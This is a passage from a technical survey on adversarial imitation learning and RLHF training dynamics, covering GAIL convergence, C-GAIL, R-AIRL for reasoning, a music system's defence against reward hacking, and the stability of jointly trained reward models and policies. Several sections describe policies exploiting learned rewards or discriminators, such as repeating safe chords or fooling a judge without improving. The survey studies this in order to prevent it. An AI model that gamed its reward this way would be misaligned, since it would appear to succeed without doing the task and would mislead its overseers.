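The proof has three steps. First, the Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is exactly guided cost learning's estimate of Z. Second, with that Z, the discriminator's loss and the inverse reinforcement learning loss have the same gradient:

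$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{\partial c_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[D_\theta\,\frac{\partial c_\theta}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where μ is an equal mix of expert and policy trajectories. Descending this gradient makes the expert's trajectories cheaper and makes trajectories in the mix more expensive, especially those that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Third, the generator's loss simplifies, because the denominators of D and 1 − D cancel:

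$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log(1-D_\theta) - \log D_\theta\big] = \log Z + \mathbb{E}_{q}[c_\theta] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q]$$

The policy treats Z as fixed, so it minimises its average cost minus its entropy, which measures how varied its behaviour is. Guided cost learning trains its policy on the same objective.

This change makes the reward independent of the policy, because the discriminator is optimal when e^(−c)/Z equals p, whatever q is. In the left–right example, the best cost makes turning left log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points better than turning right in all three rows of the table. The discriminator still outputs ½ once the policy matches the expert, but the cost inside it remains informative. Plain GAIL leaves q out, so nobody can recover the cost from its discriminator, and developers discard the discriminator after training.

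Finn and colleagues suggested that this independence might make training much more stable, but they reported no experiments. They proved that the two algorithms compute the same updates, which doesn't guarantee that the updates converge. The cost is still learned from the policy's samples, so it can be wrong where the policy seldom goes. In 2017, Fu, Luo and Levine applied the same form of discriminator to single actions instead of whole trajectories, in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL).

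A tutorial by Dai and Du (2026), *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, still treats GANs and inverse reinforcement learning as energy-based models, which assign an energy to each possible output and make low-energy outputs more likely.

### GANs as actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods, which predate GANs, also train two interacting learners. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward the actor's choices will bring. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) constructs a task in which the two designs coincide. The actor generates an image. The environment then shows either that image or a real photograph, chosen at random, and gives a reward of 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. The critic predicts the reward from the image shown, which makes it a discriminator. The actor can't observe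 which image the environment chose, and it learns only from rounds that show its own image.

In this task, the actor's images can't change its reward. This fact isn't built into the critic, so it predicts higher rewards for images with features that photographs tend to have. The actor adds those features and still earns 0, and the critic then learns to lower its predictions for them. An ordinary actor and critic have compatible objectives, since better predictions help the actor earn more. Here, each improvement by the actor makes what the critic last learned wrong, which is why the pair can oscillate as in the Dirac-GAN.

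Pfau and Vinyals then compared the tricks that each field used for stability.

| Method | What it does | Helped GANs by 2016 | Helped actor-critic by 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Pauses a learner that gets too far ahead | Yes | Yes |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales signals inside the network | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | Replaces targets of 0 and 1 with less extreme ones | Yes | Not shown |
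| Historical averaging | Penalises moving far from past parameters | Yes | Not shown |
| Minibatch discrimination | Scores samples in groups, which exposes repetition | Yes | Not shown |
| Replay buffer | Trains the critic on old samples as well as new ones | Tried without success | Yes |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the actor for varied behaviour | Not shown | Yes |

Only freezing and batch normalisation had worked in both fields. Pfau and Vinyals expected methods that encourage exploration to also make GAN samples more varied. Their attempt to use a replay buffer in a GAN failed even on simple distributions.

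The formula for D* suggests a reason for that failure. A discriminator that trains on old samples compares the expert with a mixture of past policies. Suppose the policy now turns left the correct 80% of the time, but half the buffer comes from when it turned left 50% of the time. The buffer then contains 65% left turns, and the optimal discriminator's log-odds are 0.21 for left and −0.56 for right. The discriminator therefore pushes the policy to turn left more than 80% of the time. With the known-density discriminator, developers can keep old samples if they replace q with the average density of all the policies that produced them, as Finn and colleagues mention in a footnote.

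### Does GAIL converge?

Proofs that GAIL finds the expert's policy need strong assumptions. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) summarise earlier results in *C-GAIL*. One shows that GAIL converges, though not necessarily to the expert's policy. Others prove convergence to the expert's policy, but only in special cases such as environments with linear structure. *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020) examines whether the guarantee still holds when the policy learns by policy gradients, and its result relies on a strongly concave objective. Strong concavity means that each policy has a single best reward and that training the reward pulls it back to that optimum, much as a gradient penalty pulls the Dirac-GAN's slope back to zero.

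Luo and colleagues prove that ordinary GAIL can't settle at the ideal point, where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator D outputs ½ everywhere. The cause is the entropy bonus in GAIL's objective, weighted by λ. At the ideal point, the discriminator rewards all actions equally, so only the bonus still affects the policy, and it makes the policy more random.

The theorem describes a bias, and doesn't by itself explain why training curves oscillate. In the left–right example with the reward −log(1 − D), the policy and the discriminator still have a fixed point near the expert's policy, where the discriminator's push towards the expert balances the bonus. At that point, the policy turns left 76% of the time instead of 80% with λ = 0.1, and 61% with λ = 1.

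Without the bonus, the oscillation in the example soon dies out. Luo and colleagues give equations for a simplified one-step version of GAIL, in which D has a separate value for each action. For this example, with the two probabilities always adding up to one, the equations have eigenvalues of about −0.95 ± 1.31i and −6.1, so the policy and D spiral into the correct answer. The expert and the policy both take both actions, and this overlap damps the oscillation, as it does in the noisy version of the Dirac-GAN. There is much less overlap when a robot's movements are continuous and the discriminator has only a few demonstrations to learn from.

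C-GAIL, the paper's remedy, adds a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² to keep the discriminator's output D near ½. The full version also corrects the policy's drift and provably converges in the one-step setting, but this correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which the policy is being trained to learn. The practical version therefore changes only the discriminator. This adds damping, but it doesn't guarantee convergence, and the entropy bonus still acts on the policy at the ideal point.

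The damping works well in simulation. Luo and colleagues trained policies on robot tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, with four expert demonstrations and five runs per task. Adding the penalty to a popular GAIL variant reduced the range of oscillation about tenfold on Ant, a four-legged robot, and more than threefold on Walker, a two-legged one. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, training converged five times faster. Without the penalty, scores on a reaching task kept spiking even after the policy had matched the expert.

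A separate comparison used the original GAIL. The table gives average returns, with standard deviations.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2408 ± 110 | 3465 ± 162 | 2631 ± 19 | 298 ± 1 | 2631 ± 112 |
| GAIL | 2087 ± 187 | 3293 ± 239 | 2579 ± 85 | 295 ± 3 | 2589 ± 121 |
| C-GAIL | 2411 ± 21 | 3435 ± 50 | 2636 ± 8 | 298 ± 0 | 2633 ± 12 |
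| AIRL | −121 ± 28 | 1837 ± 218 | 2536 ± 142 | 269 ± 8 | 1329 ± 134 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1937 ± 227 | 3465 ± 151 | 2830 ± 265 | 298 ± 1 | 2672 ± 95 |

C-GAIL's clearest advantage is consistency. Behavioural cloning, which has no second learner to destabilise it, beat ordinary GAIL on four of the five tasks and had a higher average than C-GAIL on three. AIRL did worst on all five, although its discriminator includes the policy's density. One set of benchmarks isn't conclusive, but these results don't support the idea that a policy-independent reward is enough to make training stable.

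### Learning to reason from worked solutions

Densities are easy to compute again when the policy is a language model, because it assigns a probability to every token, or piece of a word, that it writes. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses worked solutions to school mathematics, medical and general science questions as demonstrations. The usual way to learn from such solutions is supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behavioural cloning. The paper's method, R-AIRL, instead trains a second language model to score the reasoning and uses the log-odds of its scores as the reward. Despite the method's name, its discriminator leaves out the policy's density.

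A plain discriminator between expert and policy text was a poor reward, because it could succeed by recognising the expert's style. The researchers therefore labelled a policy solution as good if its final answer agreed with the expert's, and as bad otherwise. They also inserted errors, such as a wrong number, into expert solutions and labelled those as bad. On school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, the answer-agreement rule raised accuracy from 31% to 56% and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding the inserted errors raised the correlation to 0.54.

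The new labels also change what the discriminator measures. It no longer has to output ½ everywhere when the policy writes like the expert, because wrong answers are still labelled bad regardless of who wrote them. The trained rewards remained useful, since choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. But the method is no longer pure imitation. The paper describes it as needing no external checker, yet when a problem has one right answer, agreeing with the expert is nearly the same as being correct.

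The researchers trained the discriminator alone for 250 steps, then trained it jointly with the policy for 400. In each joint step, they updated the discriminator three times and the policy once. They argue that a single discriminator update per policy update leaves the reward noisy and easy to exploit. They trained the discriminator on a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches. They also clipped extreme rewards, but this made little difference. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings, and training without clipping scored 58%. They didn't test the buffer or the update ratio separately in their ablations, so it's unclear how much either helped.

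How often the discriminator gave a score mattered far more. With one score at the end of each solution, R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, though some differences were within the margin of error. On school mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning and 89.0% for reinforcement learning with an answer checker. With a score for every token, the same model reached only 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token multiplies the discriminator's errors and passes them on to the policy.

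In some of these runs, the learned reward rose or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% while the policy's answers got no better. Accuracy of 50% may mean that the policy matches the expert, or that it has learned to exploit the discriminator's weaknesses. The researchers could distinguish between the two only by checking answers on held-out questions.

### A discriminator as a guard on another reward

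A discriminator can supply just part of the reward. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords along with a live melody without hearing the next note. Their main reward came from fixed models that score how well the chords fit the melody. Policies learned to exploit this reward by repeating a few safe chords. A rule against playing the same chord more than four times in a row didn't prevent this, and one musician complained that an earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

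The method already included a KL penalty, but that wasn't enough on its own, so the researchers added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs. Its input is only the chords, and the policy receives −log(1 − D) in addition to the main reward, where D is the discriminator's output. The discriminator gives monotonous chords a low score, while the fixed models give a low score to realistic chords that ignore the melody.

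Wu and colleagues worried about the discriminator getting too strong, so they slowed its training. For the first 200 steps, they updated it once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when its reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, rose above 1.0. This is a version of the freezing trick that Pfau and Vinyals listed. If the policy matched real songs perfectly, D would be ½ and the reward would be log 2, or about 0.69, so the discriminator would stay frozen. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 0.63, so the discriminator resumes training only after it scores the policy's chords as more likely to be real than it would score a perfect imitation.

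R-AIRL updates its discriminator three times per policy update, while the music system does so far less than once. Their different reward formulas may explain part of this difference, though neither paper tests the other's schedule. When the discriminator is strong, the log-odds still distinguish between bad samples, but −log(1 − D) is nearly the same for all of them.

In simulation, removing only the discriminator's reward left the chords harmonious but much less varied, on both familiar and unfamiliar songs. Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems and gave the new one the highest average ratings. They rated it significantly better than the earlier reinforcement-learning system on speed of adaptation and their sense of control. The earlier system also had less training data and no entropy bonus, so the simulation is the better evidence that the discriminator itself helped.

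### Three training regimes on Hopper

A similar game can train a simulator instead of a reward. A policy trained in a learned simulator will exploit the simulator's errors, much as a policy exploits a learned reward. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) train a critic to tell real next states from simulated ones, collect more real data where the critic finds large errors, and retrain the simulator on it.

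One experiment compared three training regimes on a version of Hopper, with five runs each, and measured the simulator's error in difficult situations such as contact with the ground. Ordinary training on the initial data gave an error of 0.140 ± 0.006. The adversarial method gave 0.119 ± 0.016 when the new, difficult samples could count up to ten times as much as ordinary ones, and 0.077 ± 0.006 when they could count up to three times as much. The ordinary simulator never received the new samples, so its higher error may come from missing data. The comparison between the two adversarial regimes is cleaner and favours limiting how far each round can shift the training data.

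Dann and colleagues also prove that the simulator and the data-collecting player converge on average if both use algorithms whose average regret shrinks to zero. This doesn't rule out cycling, although they say it does. In the two-parameter games of the previous section, the average position converges while the players keep circling. The proof also needs an objective that is convex in the simulator's predictions, and a neural network's objective is generally not convex in its parameters. The smaller spread between runs shows that the limit of three made results more repeatable, but it doesn't measure whether the learners oscillated within a run.

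## What changes when the reward is fitted to human preferences

Like a GAIL discriminator, an RLHF reward model scores the policy's behaviour and learns from samples that the policy produced. The discriminator's labels record where each sample came from, whereas preference labels record which of two samples a person likes better. Because of this difference, RLHF may not circle a solution as the Dirac-GAN does, despite the similar training loop.

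### The analogy, point by point

| | GAN or adversarial imitation | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Producer of samples | Generator or policy | Policy |
| Learned judge | Discriminator | Reward model |
| Judge's training data | Real samples and the producer's samples | Pairs of the producer's samples |
| Content of a label | Where the sample came from | Which sample a person prefers |
| Best judge once the producer is ideal | Same score for everything | Same ranking as before |
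| Opposed objectives | Yes, in the standard form | Not in general |

The first three rows support the analogy, and the last three count against it.

Suppose a policy learns to write an answer identical to one of the expert's. A discriminator then sees the same text with both labels, so it can do no better than guess. People comparing that answer with a worse one will still prefer it.

The standard GAN game is zero-sum because the discriminator maximizes the same objective that the generator minimizes. RLHF is not zero-sum, since adding ten points to every answer's reward raises the policy's objective by ten without changing the reward model's loss. The reward model can also predict people's choices as well as their inconsistency allows while the policy gets the highest reward it can under the KL penalty.

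A discriminator's target changes with every policy update, because its optimal log-odds are log p − log q, where p is the data distribution and q is the policy's. When the reward is fitted to human preferences instead, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the true reward predicts their choices whichever policy wrote the answers. The target therefore stays fixed only if people's preferences do, and someone who has just read a hundred flattering answers may judge the next one differently.

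A reward model can be trained like a discriminator. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025) trains a reward model, GAN-RM, to distinguish a few hundred samples that people like from a generative model's outputs. This avoids collecting human comparisons, but the labels record only which of the two sets a sample came from. If developers kept retraining such a model as the generator improved, its target would move like a discriminator's.

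### The coupled updates as one matrix

The eigenvalue test for GANs also works for RLHF. The following derivation is not taken from a published paper, though each step is standard. With infinitely small steps, the policy's parameters θ climb their objective J while the reward model's parameters φ descend their loss L:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi), \qquad \frac{d\phi}{dt} = -\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

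L depends on θ because the policy writes the answers that people compare. The Jacobian has four blocks:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} \dfrac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta^2} & \dfrac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta} & -\dfrac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi^2} \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal blocks describe how each learner's update depends on its own parameters. The top-right block is the reward model's effect on the policy's update, and the bottom-left block is the policy's effect on the reward model's update. In the Dirac-GAN, the diagonal is zero and the other two entries have opposite signs, which is why the two parameters circle the equilibrium.

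To find the bottom-left block for preferences, let p*(y₁ ≻ y₂) be the chance that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂, and let Δ be the difference in their learned rewards. The reward model's update is then

$$-\nabla_\phi L = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(p^*(y_1\succ y_2) - \sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\Delta\Big]$$

The inner bracket is the prediction error on one pair. If the reward model fits the preferences exactly, this error is zero for every pair. The policy can change only how often each pair appears, so the weighted average of these errors stays zero when the policy changes. The bottom-left block is therefore zero at the solution.

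This makes the matrix block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of the two diagonal blocks. Each diagonal block contains the second derivatives of a single objective, so its eigenvalues are real and the coupling causes no rotation.

The top-right block is still there, so a wrong reward still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. A policy that starts at the right answer can move away from it temporarily, then return as the reward improves. On a training curve, this may look like the start of an oscillation.

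### Two answers, two kinds of label

A small example makes the difference visible. A policy chooses between answers A and B and picks A with probability p = σ(θ). The true reward of A is one point higher, so people prefer it 73% of the time. The reference policy is 50–50 and β = 1. The reward model learns one number, g, its estimate of the gap. Each comparison uses two independent answers from the policy. The updates are

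$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)(g-\theta), \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = 2p(1-p)\big(\sigma(1)-\sigma(g)\big)$$

They stop at g = 1 and θ = 1, where the policy picks A 73% of the time. The Jacobian there is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.197 & 0.197 \\ 0 & -0.077 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are −0.197 and −0.077. Both are real and negative, so the pair settles without circling.

Now replace the preferences with an expert who picks A 73% of the time. The judge compares one expert answer with one policy answer and learns to identify the expert's. The policy trains on the judge's scores with no KL penalty. At the solution the policy again picks A 73% of the time, but the learned gap is zero, and the Jacobian becomes

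$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.197 \\ -0.098 & -0.098 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are −0.049 ± 0.130i, so the pair spirals inwards, and its distance from the solution shrinks by about 91% on each lap. Adding the KL penalty from the preference version changes the eigenvalues to −0.17 ± 0.14i. This penalty damps the spiral faster, but the pair still rotates, and the solution moves to a policy that picks A only 62% of the time.

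### When the result fails

The zero block depends on the reward model being able to fit the preferences. A misspecified reward model can make its errors cancel on average but can't remove the error on every pair. When the policy shifts, some pairs become more common, the errors stop cancelling, and the reward model's update is no longer zero. Rotation then becomes possible. With one parameter on each side, it requires the two couplings to have opposite signs and be strong enough to outweigh the difference between the diagonal entries.

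The policy's samples must also vary enough to determine the reward. A pair of identical answers gives no information about the gap. In the example, 39% of pairs contain both answers at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the policy at the solution picks A 99.995% of the time, and only about one pair in 11,000 contains both. The reward model's eigenvalue shrinks from −0.077 to about −0.000018, so it corrects errors about 4,300 times more slowly. A wrong reward can therefore persist for a very long time even though the learners don't circle, and this is how premature convergence begins.

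As with GANs, the test applies only near a solution. It also assumes plain gradient steps, but most optimisers use momentum, which can make even a single learner overshoot on a fixed loss. Real labels are noisy, so the reward model's update at the solution is zero only on average, and the parameters jitter around that point.

### Policy training as a search for errors

Far from a solution, the comparison with GANs looks better. A policy in training raises its learned reward, and one way to do that is to find answers that the reward model overrates. *The Flip Side of RLHF* builds on this observation and writes both learners' objectives as one minimax formula, as in a GAN:

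$$\min_\eta\,\max_\theta\;\Big[\mathcal{R}(\eta,\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

Here η denotes the reward model's parameters, and ℛ is its loss on the policy's samples. In practice the policy still maximises its usual penalised reward. The paper's main lemma gives conditions under which a small step on the usual objective also raises the minimax one. Let S be the average squared difference between the learned and true rewards over the policy's answers, and K the KL divergence. If δ marks the change caused by the step, the conditions are

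$$\delta S > 0, \qquad \delta\mathcal{R} \ge c\,\delta S, \qquad \beta\,\delta K < c\,\delta S$$

for some positive constant c. The step must increase the reward model's error, the loss must respond to that increase, and the KL penalty must not cancel it. Subtracting the third inequality from the second gives δℛ − βδK > 0, which is the lemma.

The lemma depends heavily on its conditions, the first of which assumes that overoptimisation is already happening. That condition fails at the solution in the matrix calculation, where the learned and true rewards differ by at most a constant for each prompt, so changing the answers can't change S. The lemma applies to a policy that is moving into regions where the reward is wrong, so it is compatible with the absence of rotation at that solution. It also guarantees only that the step raises the minimax objective a little, and the two objectives could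 still have very different maxima.

The second condition is harder to justify because the paper's method, SAVE, collects no human labels during joint training. SAVE gives the reward model an extra output that estimates the average score for each prompt. It treats answers scoring above this estimate as good and those below as bad, then trains the reward model to separate the two groups further. At the start it uses only answers at least 1.1 points from the estimate, and from halfway through training it uses all of them. The loss depends entirely on the reward model's own scores, so nothing in the procedure ensures that it rises when the true error does. If the model overrates a bad answer, that answer can be classed as good, and the update can reinforce the mistake.

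The experiments started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on preference data. The table shows its average accuracy on six benchmarks after joint training with each of two policies.

| Further training of the reward model | 3-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |
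| SAVE with the policy frozen | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| Highest-scoring answer against lowest-scoring | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group's average score in place of the learned estimate | 69.0 | 68.6 |

The frozen-policy runs are the paper's evidence for its lemma. Letting the policy learn accounts for 0.8 of the 1.3-point gain with the larger policy and 0.3 of the 0.7-point gain with the smaller one. Those differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. A learning policy might also help by providing better answers as data, without acting as an adversary.

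The last two rows show that self-labelling is fragile. Replacing SAVE's learned estimate with the average score of the sampled answers lowered accuracy by 7.7 points with the smaller policy and 8.7 with the larger. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest barely improved on the starting reward model, and the paper gives an example of why. Asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film, the policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which scored 7.469 and 7.719. Both answers are correct, but the pairing method labels the higher-scoring one as better and teaches the reward model to widen the gap. SAVE put both in the good group because their scores were above its estimate of 5.375 for that prompt.

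The SAVE reward model trained a fresh policy well, which fits the GAN comparison badly, because a GAN discriminator at equilibrium is useless for training a new generator. On AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares answers with those of GPT-5.2, the larger policy's length-corrected win rate was 51.7% after training on the original reward and 53.3% after joint training. A fresh policy trained on the finished reward model reached 54.2%. However, the reward model started from good preference data and changed slowly. Its main learning rate was a twentieth of the policy's, and the run lasted 320 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a fast-changing reward model would stay as useful.

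### Frozen judges and retrained judges

Overoptimisation and GAN collapse are easy to confuse because in both, one model is trained to score well with another, and its output can score well but look bad to people. However, the usual evidence for overoptimisation comes from reward models that stay fixed. Gao and colleagues fitted their reward model to the starting policy's answers and never updated it, whereas a GAN discriminator gets new data throughout training.

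A GAN with a frozen discriminator is a fairer comparison for those experiments. If the slope in the Dirac-GAN stays fixed at 0.5, the generator's sample moves left, passes the real data at 0 and keeps going forever, with its score improving the whole way. This is overoptimisation without circling. Retraining the discriminator stops the sample from running away but introduces the circling.

Refitting a reward model in rounds is closer to ordinary GAN training than freezing it, and should reduce overoptimisation because people can label the answers that exploited the previous version. Experiments with a frozen reward can't show whether retraining introduces a new instability. According to the matrix calculation, it need not introduce one near a solution when the reward model can fit the preferences.

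Loss of variety also has a different cause in the two systems. When a GAN generator produces one kind of image too often, q rises for that kind and the best discriminator gives it a lower score. This discourages collapse, though the generator may still collapse. A preference reward doesn't depend on how often the policy gives an answer, so an answer people like keeps its high score however often it is repeated. Only the KL penalty or an added bonus for variety discourages the repetition. Retraining the reward on accurate preferences can therefore correct an overrated answer, but it doesn't restore variety.

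### Making the reward model anticipate the policy

In ordinary joint training, each learner treats the other as fixed. A bilevel formulation changes this for the reward model. It looks for the reward with the lowest loss on answers from the policy that this same reward would produce:

$$\min_\phi\; L\big(\theta^*(\phi),\phi\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi)$$

The gradient now has two parts:

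$$\frac{dL}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi} + \left(\frac{d\theta^*}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

Ordinary reward fitting ignores how a change in the reward would change the policy, and through it the answers that people compare. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) argue in *SAIL* that leaving out this effect gives worse policies. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. PARL, an earlier method for robotics, approximated it, but Ding and colleagues warn that such approximations can be arbitrarily bad.

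SAIL avoids the problem by using the exact best policy for a fixed reward, given in the first section. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train on a fixed set of preferences, uses the same substitution. SAIL's gradient is the DPO gradient plus a term that changes which answers the policy writes. The method has one set of parameters and one objective, so there is no second learner to circle with. Ding and colleagues report that it beat existing iterative methods on open datasets.

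But the extra term can move the solution away from the true reward. In the example with answers A and B, the preference between two identical answers is random, so that pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. A pair containing both answers is easier to predict and has a loss of 0.58 at the true gap. A reward whose policy mixes the answers more can therefore lower the bilevel objective. Minimising it numerically at β = 1 gives a learned gap of about 0.80 instead of 1, and a policy that picks A 69% of the time instead of 73%. Simple alternation, which ignores the extra term, stops at the correct gap. The SAIL paper claims provable convergence to the ground truth, but any such guarantee would need an assumption that excludes this example. Anticipating the policy's response could still help when the reward model is misspecified and can't fit the preferences exactly.

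### What the convergence theorem assumes

Bilevel problems are intractable in general when the inner problem is non-convex, as it is for a neural policy. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, prove convergence by adding assumptions about the shape of the problem. The main one is weak gradient domination. If Φ(φ) is the reward model's objective after the policy has fully adapted to φ, and Φ* is its best possible value, then for some positive constant μ

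$$\sqrt{\mu}\,\big(\Phi^* - \Phi(\phi)\big) \le \|\nabla\Phi(\phi)\|$$

The theorem assumes that Φ is at its global best wherever the gradient is zero. This assumption rules out inferior local optima in the reward model's objective, so the theorem can't show whether real training avoids them.

Another assumption, similar to the condition that samples must vary, is that the policy's Fisher information stays above a fixed positive level. Fisher information measures how much the policy's probabilities respond to its parameters. For the two-answer policy it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.197 at the solution for β = 1 and 0.000045 for β = 0.1, so a policy that has nearly stopped varying comes close to violating the assumption. The proof also requires the best reward to lie within the reward model's class and the network that estimates future rewards to be accurate enough.

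Under these assumptions, reducing the squared gap (Φ* − Φ)² to ε takes on the order of ε^(−7/2) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors and some fixed errors from the networks. Halving the gap means dividing ε by four, which takes 128 times as many samples. One of the fixed errors scales as m^(−1/6)D⁷ for a value network with D layers of m neurons. If the hidden constant were 1, a two-layer network would need more than four trillion neurons per layer to bring that term below 1. The constant could be much smaller, but the bound is not a guide to practical network sizes.

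The theorem doesn't cover simple alternation between the two learners. Gaur and colleagues' algorithm trains two policies for every reward update, one on the learned reward and one on a mixture of that reward and the preference objective. It uses the difference between them to estimate how the policy would respond to a change in the reward, without inverting a matrix. The number of policy updates per reward update grows as 1/ε, so a more accurate result requires the policy to get closer to its optimum before each change in the reward.

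Convergence here also doesn't guarantee recovering the true reward. The preference objective in the paper uses the predicted probability of each choice, without the logarithm in the Bradley–Terry loss. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, a model that predicts A with probability P scores 0.73P + 0.27(1 − P), apart from a constant. This score is highest at P = 1, so the objective favours making the reward gap between A and B as large as the bounds on the reward allow. A run could therefore reach the global optimum with a reward that greatly overstates how strongly people prefer A.

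## Oscillation when the reward is accurate only near the current policy

The previous section's matrix calculation ruled out circling near a solution, but only for a reward model that can fit people's preferences exactly. When the reward model is misspecified, its best fit changes as the policy changes, so each refit gives the policy a new target.

### Each policy has its own best reward

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward fitted to the starting policy's answers can mislead later policies, so training can miss the best policy even with unlimited labels (see the first section). They propose reusing the old labels with new weights. Each comparison's weight is the probability that the current policy would write both answers, divided by the probability that the starting policy would. If each answer is now ten times as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 100. As labels accumulate,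 the refitted reward approaches the best fit for the current policy, but their bound on its error grows in proportion to the largest weight. They also warn that correcting the reward doesn't guarantee that the policy becomes optimal.

A larger reward network would fix some misspecification, but no network that gives each answer a single score can represent every pattern of preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three people whose individual rankings are consistent but whose majority preferences form a cycle. One person ranks three answers C > A > B, another B > C > A, and the third A > B > C. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

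Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry reward gets one thing right for each answer, which is how often it beats a random answer from the policy. To see why, take the derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to the reward of answer z:

$$\pi(z)\,\big[P(z \succ \pi) - P_r(z \succ \pi)\big]$$

Here P(z ≻ π) is the actual rate at which people prefer z to the policy's answers, and P_r(z ≻ π) is the rate the reward predicts. At the best fit this derivative is zero, so the two rates match, but the reward can still be wrong about individual pairs. If it is, a change in the policy can change how often each pair occurs, which changes the average and therefore the best-fitting reward.

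For the three people above, the best rewards work out as follows.

| Policy's mix of A, B and C | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

The best reward always favours the answer that beats the policy's most common one. A policy that mostly writes A learns to write C, then B, then A again, even though the people's preferences haven't changed.

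### A straight line fitted to a curve

Oscillation can also happen when preferences are perfectly consistent. In this invented example, x is an answer's length relative to the starting policy's usual length. The true reward is −(x − 1)², so x = 1 is best. The reward model can only represent straight lines of the form r = wx.

For two answers with lengths x₁ and x₂ and midpoint u, the difference in true reward is exactly 2(1 − u)(x₁ − x₂). If the policy's answers are all close to its mean m, every midpoint is close to m as well, and the best line has slope

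$$w = 2(1 - m)$$

This line ranks the policy's current answers correctly, but it has no peak. The policy then moves its mean to wherever the line's score minus a penalty of (c/2)m² is highest, which is w/c. The next mean is therefore

$$m_{\text{next}} = \frac{2(1-m)}{c}$$

The penalty has the same form as the KL penalty. If lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the KL penalty equals βm²/(2s²), so c = β/s².

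The table follows the mean over four rounds. In the last column, the policy stops halfway to its new optimum before the next refit.

| Round | c = 4 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 1, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0 | −10 | 0.625 |
| Eventually | 1/3 | Alternates for ever | Diverges | 2/3 |

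In the third column, the policy is at 2 after the first round, and the new line correctly assigns higher reward to shorter answers. Training on this line moves the policy to −2. The line predicts a gain of 8 points, but the true reward falls from −1 to −9. If lengths had to stay between 0 and 2, the mean length would jump between those limits forever, with a true reward of −1 at both.

Each version has a fixed point at m = 2/(c + 2), which maximises the true reward minus the penalty because the line has the correct slope there. But each round multiplies the policy's signed distance from this point by −2/c, so the policy lands on the other side each time and gets closer only if c is above 2.

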